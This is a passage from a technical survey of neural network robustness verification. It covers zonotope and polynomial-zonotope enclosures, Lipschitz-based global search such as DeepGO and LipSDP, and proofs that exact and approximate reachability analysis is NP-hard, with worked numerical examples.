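| Total | 17 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

The results for property 3 are the most reliable part of this comparison, because those for property 2 conflict. Zonotopes took about 0.1 seconds or less per case, while the other two methods usually took about 6 seconds. These times are little evidence of how fast the original DeepPoly is, because Tran and colleagues re-implemented it in their own tool and used linear programs to find the neuron ranges. The comparison is also dated, because leading verifiers now combine enclosures with splitting.

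### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope can include squares and products of the factors, such as e1² or e1·e2, so the set can be curved and non-convex. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces each neuron's activation function with a polynomial plus an error term that covers the difference. The method handles affine layers exactly.

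A quadratic is enough to prove that the example network is robust. On [-2, 2], the ReLU equals 0.5·z + 0.2·z² plus a remainder between 0 and 0.3125. Adding the two neurons gives

y = x1 + 0.4·(x1² + x2²) + r, with r between 0 and 0.625

The squares z1² and z2² contain the products 2·x1·x2 and -2·x1·x2, which cancel because both polynomials use the same factors. The largest possible value is 1 + 0.8 + 0.625 = 2.425, just below A's score of 2.5. The bound depends on the choice of polynomial. The quadratic with the smallest maximum error on [-2, 2] is 0.5·z + 0.25·z² + 0.125, whose error is at most 0.125, but it gives an upper bound of exactly 2.5, which does not rule out a tie.

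The drawback is the number of terms. With 784 pixels varying independently, there are 307,720 possible squares and products of two factors, and higher degrees add many more. Programs therefore have to discard or merge terms, which enlarges the set.

Studying perturbations with few degrees of freedom is one way to keep the number of terms small. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) analysed an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. They let the brightness of the whole image change by up to 0.30 and its contrast by up to 30%, so two factors described every perturbation. Using intervals, they could not prove robustness for any of 60 test digits, even for small fractions of these changes. When only the contrast varied, they used degree-4 polynomial zonotopes to prove robustness over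 the full range for 58 of the 60. This shows how much the shared factors matter in a deep network, but a test with only two factors does not show that the method can handle independent changes to every pixel.

Polynomials are especially useful when the perturbation is nonlinear. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks built as analog circuits, in which small manufacturing differences alter the weights. They modelled each weight as a polynomial in two properties of the transistors, plus a small error term. For one example from a dataset of iris flowers, the polynomial zonotope proved the classification correct, while an ordinary zonotope crossed the decision boundary. The proof covers only the modelled range of variation, a range they chose to include about 99% of simulated circuits.

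### What is lost when each ReLU is enclosed separately

The table compares the methods on the example network. The areas are for the region enclosing one ReLU's graph for z between -2 and 2, and a smaller area means a closer fit.

| Enclosure | Area around one ReLU | Range of y | Verdict when A scores 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8 | [0, 4] | unknown |
| Zonotope | 4 | [-1, 3] | unknown |
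| Linear bounds with α = 0 | 4 | [0, 3] | unknown |
| Triangle | 2 | [0, 3] | unknown |
| First quadratic above | 1.25 | [-0.6, 2.425] | proved |

The triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, but its upper bound on y is 50% too high because it encloses each ReLU separately, using only that neuron's own input. The true hidden-layer values satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Neither triangle includes this inequality, because each describes only one of the two outputs.

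The input (1, 1) shows how using separate triangles loses the link between the two neurons. At this input, z1 = 2 and z2 = 0, so the true outputs are h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The triangle for the second neuron also allows h2 = 1 when z2 = 0, because the upper line from (-2, 0) to (2, 2) passes through (0, 1), its midpoint. The inputs (-1, 1) and (1, -1) produce the two end points, and h1 = 0 at both. Averaging the network's true outputs at these inputs therefore gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, but the separate triangles allow h1 = 2 with h2 = 1, and so y = 3.

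The true set of hidden values in this example is a triangle, which is convex, so using a convex enclosure does not cause the failure. A method that enclosed both neurons together could add the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 and prove the property. Kopetzki and Günnemann instead compute a separate zonotope for each sign pattern. This gives the correct maximum of 2 in the example, but the number of zonotopes can double with every unstable neuron unless the user limits it.

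Separate ranges also lose information when the perturbation set is a ball instead of a box, because in a ball a large change to one input limits the changes to the others. On the disc of radius 1, max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) is at most √2 (about 1.41). Linear bounds that use only the separate ranges [-1, 1] give an upper bound of (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 1.71 on the disc. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that for one ReLU layer on a ball centred at zero, taking the ball's shape into account can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √n for n inputs, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

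### How the looseness grows

A larger ε makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each one. Take a first-layer neuron whose input is z0 at the centre of the perturbation set, and let s be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Its input ranges from z0 - ε·s to z0 + ε·s. As long as ε·s is at most |z0|, the neuron is stable and a zonotope adds no error. Beyond that, the DeepZ rule adds an error term of size

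μ = (ε²·s² - z0²)/(4·ε·s)

For large ε this approaches ε·s/4. The effect is easy to see in the example network if the perturbation set is a box of radius ε around (0.5, 0):

| ε | True maximum of y | Upper bound from zonotope or triangle | Upper bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 |

At ε = 0.2 both neurons are stable, so the zonotope and the triangle are exact. At 0.5 they are slightly loose but still prove that A wins, while intervals do not. At 1.0 the property is false.

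Depth makes this worse because each layer starts from the previous layer's enclosure. Each neuron's error term has its own independent factor, so the terms' absolute contributions add up in the next layer. The wider ranges make more neurons unstable and give each a larger error term. The number of unstable neurons therefore affects both the size of the final error and the amount of computation needed to calculate it.

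Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to make robustness easier to prove. DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 7 to 17 seconds because more neurons became unstable as ε grew, and each unstable neuron adds a factor. Some images must also lose their robustness as ε grows, but the experiment does not separate these from images for which the enclosure became too loose to prove robustness.

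Tran and colleagues also used the three approximate methods in their search for the largest provable ε around an image of the digit 1, on networks of different depths.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
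| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |

With one hidden layer, the methods agree to within the search's tolerance of 0.0001. They all compute the same exact ranges for the first layer's inputs, so differences between the shapes can affect neuron ranges only from the second layer onwards. For the network with 140 neurons, exact analysis proved a radius of at least 0.0058, so even the radius proved with the star was at least 17% smaller. These figures come from a single image, and the networks differ in width as well as depth, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how fast the gap grows with depth.

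Xie and Alanwar's results separate the effects of depth and ε more clearly. They trained tanh networks to classify points on a plane into three intertwined spiral arms, then measured the share of the plane on which they could not prove that the label stays constant within ε. One version of their method uses Taylor polynomials, which fit the activation function best at the centre of its range, and the other uses Chebyshev polynomials, which fit it well over the whole range.

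| Hidden layers | ε | Unproved area, Taylor | Unproved area, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 58.0% | 52.0% |

Part of each area is truly unsafe, because every point close enough to a decision boundary can change class. But both networks classify about 99% of new points correctly, so their boundaries are probably similar, and most of the increase from three layers to six probably comes from looseness. The difference between the two polynomials comes entirely from looseness, because the network and inputs are the same. Chebyshev polynomials had no such advantage on ReLU layers.

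In language models, the accumulated error can make an enclosure useless before it reaches the layer of interest. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to bound how far a simpler, more interpretable network can deviate from part of a language model when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They report that enclosures carried through the model's layers often become too conservative for this purpose. They therefore built a new set at each layer around the internal values that sampled inputs produced there. This avoids the accumulated error, but the set may leave out values that other synonyms would produce. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that each block's outputs lie inside the set assumed for the next block. Their sets are still too small for that, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

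## Bounding the output range with a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant can bound a network's outputs without carrying a set through the layers. It is a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. For class B's score in the example network, K = 2 when the change in the input is measured in the maximum norm. B scores 0 at the centre of the square, and every point of the square is within 1 of the centre, so B scores at most 2 throughout the square. One run of the network and a valid K are enough to prove that A wins.

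If K is larger or the margin smaller, a single run may not settle the question, but further runs can. DeepGO, which Ruan and colleagues built in 2018, chooses these runs systematically. It searches the perturbation set for the lowest and highest values of w, a quantity computed from the network's outputs, such as the margin or the probability of one class. Since w is continuous, it also takes every value in between, so these two values give its whole range. The search treats the network as a black box and needs only K, so it also works for sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers.

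### The search along one input

Suppose that only one input x varies. After a run at a point p, the Lipschitz constant guarantees for every x that

w(x) ≥ w(p) - K·|x - p|

The right-hand side is a tent with its peak at p. Several runs give several tents, and the highest tent at each x is the best lower bound there. Together they form a sawtooth line that touches w at the sampled points and never rises above it. Between two neighbouring samples p < q, the sawtooth is lowest at

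x = (p + q)/2 - (w(q) - w(p))/(2K)

where its height is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 - K·(q - p)/2

The search for the minimum then goes as follows:

1. Run the network at both ends of the interval.
2. Compute z for every pair of neighbouring samples. The smallest z is a lower bound l on the minimum of w.
3. Take the smallest value of w found so far as an upper bound u. It is an upper bound because a real input produces it.
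4. Stop if u - l is at most a chosen tolerance τ. Otherwise, run the network where the sawtooth is lowest and go back to step 2.

The maximum of w is the minimum of -w with its sign reversed, so the same search finds both.

If x2 is fixed at 0 and x1 varies from -1 to 1, the margin of class A in the example network is 2.5 - 2·max(0, x1), and its true minimum is 0.5. The table shows the lower bound l for the true K and for twice that value.

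| Runs of the network | l with K = 2 | l with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | -0.5 | -2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | -0.25 |
| 4 | finished | -0.25 |
| 5 | finished | 0.3125 |

With K = 2, the third run closes the gap. With K = 4, it takes five runs to make l positive, which is enough to prove robustness. Too large a K requires extra runs, but the bound stays correct.

### Several inputs

For two inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. It defines φ(x1) as the minimum of w(x1, x2) over x2, then searches for the minimum of φ as it would for any function of one input. Each time the outer search evaluates φ, an inner search over x2 computes the value. With d inputs there are d levels of search, and only the innermost level runs the network.

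Each inner search finds its minimum only to within τ. Ruan and colleagues show that these errors add up from level to level, so the total error grows linearly with d. For a proof, each inner search must return its lower bound l rather than its upper bound u, because u may be too high, which can push the final "lower bound" above the true minimum. The value of l may be too low, but this only lowers the outer sawtooth and leaves the final bound valid.

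### The 2018 experiments

Ruan and colleagues first compared DeepGO with two tools for ReLU networks, Reluplex and SHERLOCK. SHERLOCK computes output ranges by alternating a local gradient search with mixed-integer programming, a method for solving linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. The researchers used six test networks, each with two inputs between 0 and 10 and one output, and set τ to 0.01.

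| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 838 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 478 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 588 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO was on average 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the last two of the six networks. On the first four, it was about twice as fast. Ruan and colleagues copied the times for the other two tools from the SHERLOCK paper instead of running the tools themselves. That paper's experiments used a more powerful machine, and Ruan and colleagues trained their own networks on its data, so the comparison involves different hardware and different weights.

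The second set of experiments used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels. For 20 images, Ruan and colleagues chose four groups of 8 pixels, which they called features, and let every pixel in a group take any value from black to white. Unlike the usual ε-box, this perturbation set lets 8 of the 196 pixels change completely while the others stay fixed.

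The shallowest network classified one unmodified image of a 0 correctly with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO calculated that this confidence stays between 74.36% and 99.98% as one feature of the image varies. The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so no other class can exceed 25.64%, and Ruan and colleagues reported the network as guaranteed safe on that set of images. For an image of a 9 and a different feature, the deepest network's confidence in the right answer ranged from 1.8% to 100%. The image at the lower end is a counterexample, which the network classified as an 8. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and feature.

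### What the cost depends on

Ruan and colleagues state that DeepGO's performance does not depend on the size of the network. The times in the table partly support this, since the network with 1,000 neurons took less time than either network with 500. But each run of a larger network takes longer, and the number of runs depends on K, which can grow with every layer. The claim is true only of the number of runs, and only when K, the tolerance and the number of inputs are fixed.

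The number of inputs matters far more. If each one-dimensional search takes m samples, plain nesting over d inputs needs m^d runs of the network. With ten samples per pixel, 8 pixels need 10^8 runs, which take almost three hours at a tenth of a millisecond each. At the same speed, 16 pixels would take more than 30,000 years. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepGO as able to handle state-of-the-art networks but restricted by the number of inputs that vary.

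Plain nesting wastes many of these runs because it finishes every inner search to full precision, even where the values are clearly too high to include the minimum. DeepGO draws on an adaptive scheme, introduced in *Adaptive nested optimization scheme for multidimensional global search* (Gergel, Gergel and Grishagin, 2016), that keeps all the one-dimensional searches open at once. The scheme scores each search by its most promising interval and makes the next run in the search with the best score. On one two-input test function, it took 257 evaluations, compared with 1,139 for plain nesting. A later comparison in *Convergence conditions and numerical comparison of global optimization methods* (Grishagin, Israfilov and Sergeyev, 2018) also favoured the adaptive scheme.

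No choice of samples removes the exponential growth in general. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) determined, up to a logarithmic factor, how many evaluations a search needs if it must also certify its answer. For a minimum, the number is roughly proportional to the integral over X of

1/(w(x) - min w + τ)^d

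Regions where w is far above its minimum add little to the integral, so an adaptive search can sample them sparsely. If w is almost flat across X, the search has to rule out a dip between samples everywhere, and the number of runs approaches (K/τ)^d. A network whose output hardly changes on X is therefore among the hardest to bound to a small tolerance. Proving robustness takes fewer runs, because τ can be almost as large as the margin. But the exponent is still d, so doubling K can multiply the number of runs by 2^8 = 256 when 8 pixels vary.

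### Estimating K from the samples

The guarantee requires a K at least as large as the true constant. Ruan and colleagues also describe a practical shortcut, in which the search estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that the search still converges, because the steepest sampled slope approaches the true maximum as the samples fill the interval. The argument does not cover a finite number of samples, and the search uses the same estimate to decide when to stop.

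Suppose a function on [0, 1] is zero except within 0.05 of x = 0.3, where it falls linearly to -1 and rises linearly back to zero. Its true K is 20. Samples at 0, 0.5 and 1 are all zero, so every slope between them is zero, and so is the estimated K, whatever η is. The sawtooth is then flat, l and u are both zero, and the search stops with a minimum of 0 instead of -1. If the margin is this function plus 0.5, the tool reports a minimum margin of 0.5 and returns "proved", although the margin at 0.3 is -0.5.

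Setting a floor of 1 for K does not help, because the lowest point of the sawtooth is then -0.25, which still leaves an apparent margin of 0.25. With K = 20, the lowest point after three samples is -5, and the search has to continue until it finds the dip.

No rule based only on the samples can close this gap, because a steeper dip could always fit between them. Bachoc and colleagues therefore assume a known bound on K, and consider it unlikely that a certified search could adapt to an unknown one. Gergel and colleagues use estimated slopes, but their convergence theorem assumes that the estimate eventually exceeds twice the true constant, which no one can verify from the samples.

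A search that estimates K is therefore unsound, although any counterexample it finds is real. Ruan and colleagues report no value of K for the MNIST networks, so the lower end of the range [74.36%, 99.98%] could depend on either a proven constant or an estimated one. The experiments' tolerance of 0.05 may matter too. If it applied at each of the eight levels and the inner searches returned values that were too high, the seven inner levels could raise the lower end by up to 35 percentage points, which is more than the 24 points between it and the 50% that guarantees the decision.

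### Proven bounds on K

Computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, so practical methods compute an upper bound. The simplest method multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. In the maximum norm, this factor is the largest row sum of absolute weights. A ReLU never stretches a change, so the product is a valid K. Both layers of the example network have norm 2, so K = 4. This gives y ≤ 4, whereas the smallest valid K, which is 2, gives y ≤ 2. The product ignores how z1 and z2 depend on each other, as does interval arithmetic, which gives the same bound.

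The factor by which the product of the layer norms overestimates K can double with every layer. The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, -x) has K = 1, but its layer norms multiply to 2. Ten copies in a row still compute |x|, but their layer norms multiply to 1,024.

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtains smaller bounds by using more information about the activation function. Compare any two inputs to the network, and let Δz be the difference in a neuron's input and Δh the difference in its output. The product bound uses only the fact that Δh is no larger than Δz in size, which would allow the output to fall as the input rises. The slope between two points on a ReLU's graph is in fact always between 0 and 1, so Δh·(Δz - Δh) is never negative. LipSDP gives each neuron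 i a weight λi ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest K² such that

K²·|Δx|² - |Δf|² ≥ 2·Σ λi·Δhi·(Δzi - Δhi)

for all possible values of Δx and the Δhi. Here |Δx| and |Δf| are the Euclidean lengths of the changes in the network's input and output. The right-hand side cannot be negative for the actual network, so |Δf| is at most K·|Δx|. Finding the smallest K² is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. For |x|, setting both weights to 1 and K to 1 makes the left side minus the right side equal to (Δx - Δh1 + Δh2)². This is never negative, so LipSDP finds the true constant.

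It does not help with the example network. In the Euclidean norm, both layers have norm √2, and the product of 2 is already the true constant. But the corners of the square are √2 away from the centre, so the bound on y is 2√2, or about 2.83, and the verdict is "unknown". For a box with n inputs, this change of norm can loosen the bound by a factor of √n. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) mentions an extension from 2022 that works with the maximum norm directly.

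Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of neurons. For a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron's running time rose from 5 seconds with 500 neurons to 735 seconds with 3,000. They also bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer parts and multiplying the parts' bounds, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness.

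On MNIST networks, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than two earlier methods. Fazlyab and colleagues also say its bounds nearly equal the true constant K, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compare the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower limit on K. For ReLU networks, this norm can exceed K. For example, the function max(0, x) - max(0, -x) equals x, so K = 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

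LipSDP-Network, the most precise variant, turned out to be wrong. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve, so its K is about 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive K for this network, however small. The variant's constraint on pairs of neurons assumes that if one neuron's input rises by more than another's, its output must rise by at least as much as the other's. This fails when, for example, one ReLU's input goes from -1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, because the first output stays at zero while the second rises by 1. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use this constraint, and their bounds remain valid. A verifier that relied on LipSDP-Network could return "proved" for a network that is not robust, even if its search was correct.

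Later work has mainly made the valid variants faster. Xue and colleagues split LipSDP's large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and helps most with deep networks. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this kind as much less scalable than the product of norms.

All these bounds hold for every input, but DeepGO needs K only on the perturbation set, where K may be much smaller. In the example network, both ReLUs output zero throughout the box of radius 0.2 around (-0.5, 0), so K is zero there. The enclosures from the previous section can supply such a local bound by showing which neurons are stable. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that these local bounds become uninformative when the set is large.

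### Later tools from the same group

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) applies the nested search to recurrent networks, which process sequences. Its method, DeepAgn, repeats the search for different values of ε to find the largest radius at which the decision stays the same. For one recurrent MNIST network, DeepAgn found an average radius of 0.52. POPQORN, a method based on linear bounds, proved only 0.02, and an attack found counterexamples at an average of 0.84.

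DeepAgn's figure is plausible because it lies between the other two, but the tool uses the same slope-based estimate of K as DeepGO. When Zhang and colleagues set K too low, at 0.1, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius. Values of 1 or more gave the right radius but took more iterations. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change. In a test on audio clips, the team varied only 7 of 8,000 input values.

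GeoRobust avoids the problem of searching over many pixels by searching over at most four parameters that transform the whole image. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used it to look for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling for 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A search took a few seconds on average for ResNet50, a widely used image network. Larger networks tended to be more robust to these changes.

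GeoRobust searches with DIRECT, which repeatedly cuts the most promising boxes of parameters into thirds and doesn't need K to choose them. With n parameters and at most D cuts along each, it runs the network up to 3^(nD) times, as many as a full grid. Given enough time, it converges to the true minimum, but computing a lower bound when it stops still requires K, which GeoRobust estimates from the slopes between the transformations it has tried. A rotated image that the network misclassifies is a valid counterexample, but a positive lower bound could be wrong because the estimate of K may be too small, as in the example with the dip at 0.3.

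## How hard exact analysis is in the worst case

Every exact method described so far can take exponential time, and complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid this on every network. A yes/no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists.

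The reachability problem is to decide whether a given network has any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. If the output constraints describe the bad outputs, "yes" means that the network violates the property being checked. This problem is NP-complete.

### The original proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues stated the result in their 2017 paper introducing Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found errors in both halves of the proof.

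Katz and colleagues used a violating input as the certificate to show that reachability belongs to NP. A program runs the network on that input and checks the output. This takes polynomial time only if some violating input is short when written out, and the proof did not establish that one always is. Sälzer and Lange chose a different certificate, which records whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. With the signs fixed, a linear program determines whether any allowed input has those signs and produces a bad output, as in the star-set method's final check. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the expanded version of their paper, also fills the gap in the original proof, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution always has a short one.

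A violation has a short proof that can be checked quickly, but a "proved" verdict may not. If every robust network had such a proof of its robustness, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

Sälzer and Lange's certificate also implies that exact analysis takes polynomial time if the number of unstable neurons stays below some fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. Each sign pattern takes one linear program to check, and limiting the number of unstable neurons limits the number of patterns.

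The other half of the proof, NP-hardness, starts from a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The proof turns the formula into a network by making each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The difficulty is that the network also accepts every number in between.

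Katz and colleagues tried to exclude those numbers with a small subnetwork that computes max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x + ε - 1), where ε is a small constant. They claimed that its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1, but this happens for every x from 0 to 1. If all variables equal 0.5, so do all literals, and the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, which the rest of the network accepts as true. The constructed network could therefore reach its target output for every formula, satisfiable or not. Sälzer and Lange replaced the subnetwork with one that computes |x - 0.5| - 0.5, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also published their own repair of this half of the proof. A separate proof by Ruan and colleagues treated every negative number as "false", which fails because -3 and -1 have different signs after adding 2.

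Sälzer and Lange then showed that reachability is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m ReLUs, and its output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A separate construction has eight layers but uses only three numbers as weights and biases: zero, one positive value and one negative value. The positive and negative values can be almost anything, so the hardness does not depend on unusual weights.

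### Turning a formula into a network

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that is short enough to work through by hand. Take this formula with two clauses:

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or not X2 or not X3)

The first clause requires at least one true variable and the second at least one false one. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 range from 0 to 1. A literal has the value x if it is a plain variable and 1 - x if it is a negation. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

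- Each of its three literals has a neuron that computes max(0, value - 1/2), with output weight 2/3.
- One overflow neuron computes max(0, average of the three values - 1/3), with output weight -1.

The network's output is the sum of the contributions from all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, each true literal contributes 1/3, and the overflow neuron subtracts (t - 1)/3 when t ≥ 1 literals in the clause are true. A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 whether it has one, two or three true literals, and a false clause contributes 0.

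| Input (x1, x2, x3) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | -1/6 | -1/6 | -1/3 |

The last two rows suggest that inputs between 0 and 1 gain nothing, and Soltanalian proves this in general. Let δ be an input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Rearranging the formula for the output shows that each clause contributes the average of its literals' values, capped at 1/3, minus the average of their δs. Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals had a value equal to its δ, so the clause contributed at most zero before rounding. If it is true after rounding, it contributed at most 1/3. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and for a formula with m clauses the maximum is

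(m - smallest possible number of false clauses)/3

This turns satisfiability into a robustness question. Let class B's score be the network's output and class A's score be the constant m/3 - 1/6. The perturbation set is the box of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, and A wins at that point. If some assignment satisfies the formula, B scores m/3 at that assignment and wins. Otherwise B scores at most (m - 1)/3 anywhere in the box, so A wins on the whole box. In the two-clause example, A scores 1/2, and the satisfying assignment (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample to robustness.

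An unsatisfiable formula needs more clauses. With three variables, there are eight ways to choose which literals to negate, and a formula containing all eight clauses has exactly one false clause under every assignment. B's maximum is then 7/3, A scores 2.5, and the network is robust. A formula with m clauses needs only 4m ReLUs, so a complete verifier that ran in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Soltanalian also used a standard optimiser to maximise the networks for 18 random formulas, and the results matched the predicted values to within rounding error.

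The hardness proofs build networks from formulas, and such networks are very different from those trained on data. NP-hardness means that no algorithm is fast on every network (unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm), but it does not predict the running time on any particular one. Sälzer and Lange correctly write that practical applications easily meet the structural requirements for hardness. These architectures can therefore encode hard problems, but this does not show that training produces such encodings. The ACAS Xu networks have many more layers and neurons than the hardness proofs require, and nnenum still analysed them exactly.

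### Approximate answers

The enclosures described earlier give up exactness for speed, but guaranteeing that the bounds are always reasonably close is NP-hard too. Soltanalian uses a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3·m in the second. A polynomial-time method whose upper bound was never more than 11% too high could therefore tell the two cases apart, and so could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The triangle relaxation's upper bound for the example network was 50% too high.

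Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output to within any constant factor. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. A method that always estimated the maximum to within a factor of 1,000 would decide this, because its estimate would be zero when the maximum is zero and positive when the maximum is positive. An enclosure can still be sound and fast to compute, but unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a tight enclosure for every network.

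The smallest adversarial perturbation, meaning the smallest ε at which a counterexample exists, is just as hard to approximate. This follows from adding a layer to the front of Soltanalian's network that uses max(0, x) - max(0, x - 1) to keep each value between 0 and 1. If the formula is satisfiable, a counterexample exists within 0.5 of the centre; otherwise, no input changes the decision, however far away. An estimate within any factor of the true distance would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

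Computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant K is also NP-hard, and Froese and colleagues prove that this is true even for networks with one hidden layer, in all the usual norms. With two hidden layers, even approximating K to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Methods such as LipSDP give valid bounds on K, but those bounds therefore aren't guaranteed to be close on every network. Froese and colleagues did find an exception for a restricted class, input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. Their K can be computed in polynomial time if the size of a change is measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

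### Networks with few inputs

The constructions above use at least one input per variable, so they don't show that exact analysis is hard for networks with few inputs. If the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are fixed, the earlier limit on the number of linear regions, of order n^((ℓ-1)d), is polynomial in the layer width n, so enumerating the regions takes polynomial time. But the limit can still grow very quickly with n because the exponent can be large. For ACAS Xu, it is 6 × 5 = 30.

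A much better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of the network's size. Its running time would have the form f(d)·N^c, where N is the size, c is a constant and f is any function of d, however fast it grows. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. For example, with N = 1,000 and d = 5, N^d is 10^15, but 2^d·N² is only 32 million.

Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. They start from the clique problem, which asks whether a network of points and links contains k points that are all linked to each other. Trying every group of k points takes about n^k steps for n points, and researchers have long assumed that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in k. It is the standard hard problem for the class W[1], as 3-SAT is for NP. They convert a version of the problem, in which the points have k colours and the clique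 must contain one of each, into a neural network with one hidden layer. The number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, so if verification were fixed-parameter tractable in d, finding cliques would be fixed-parameter tractable in k.

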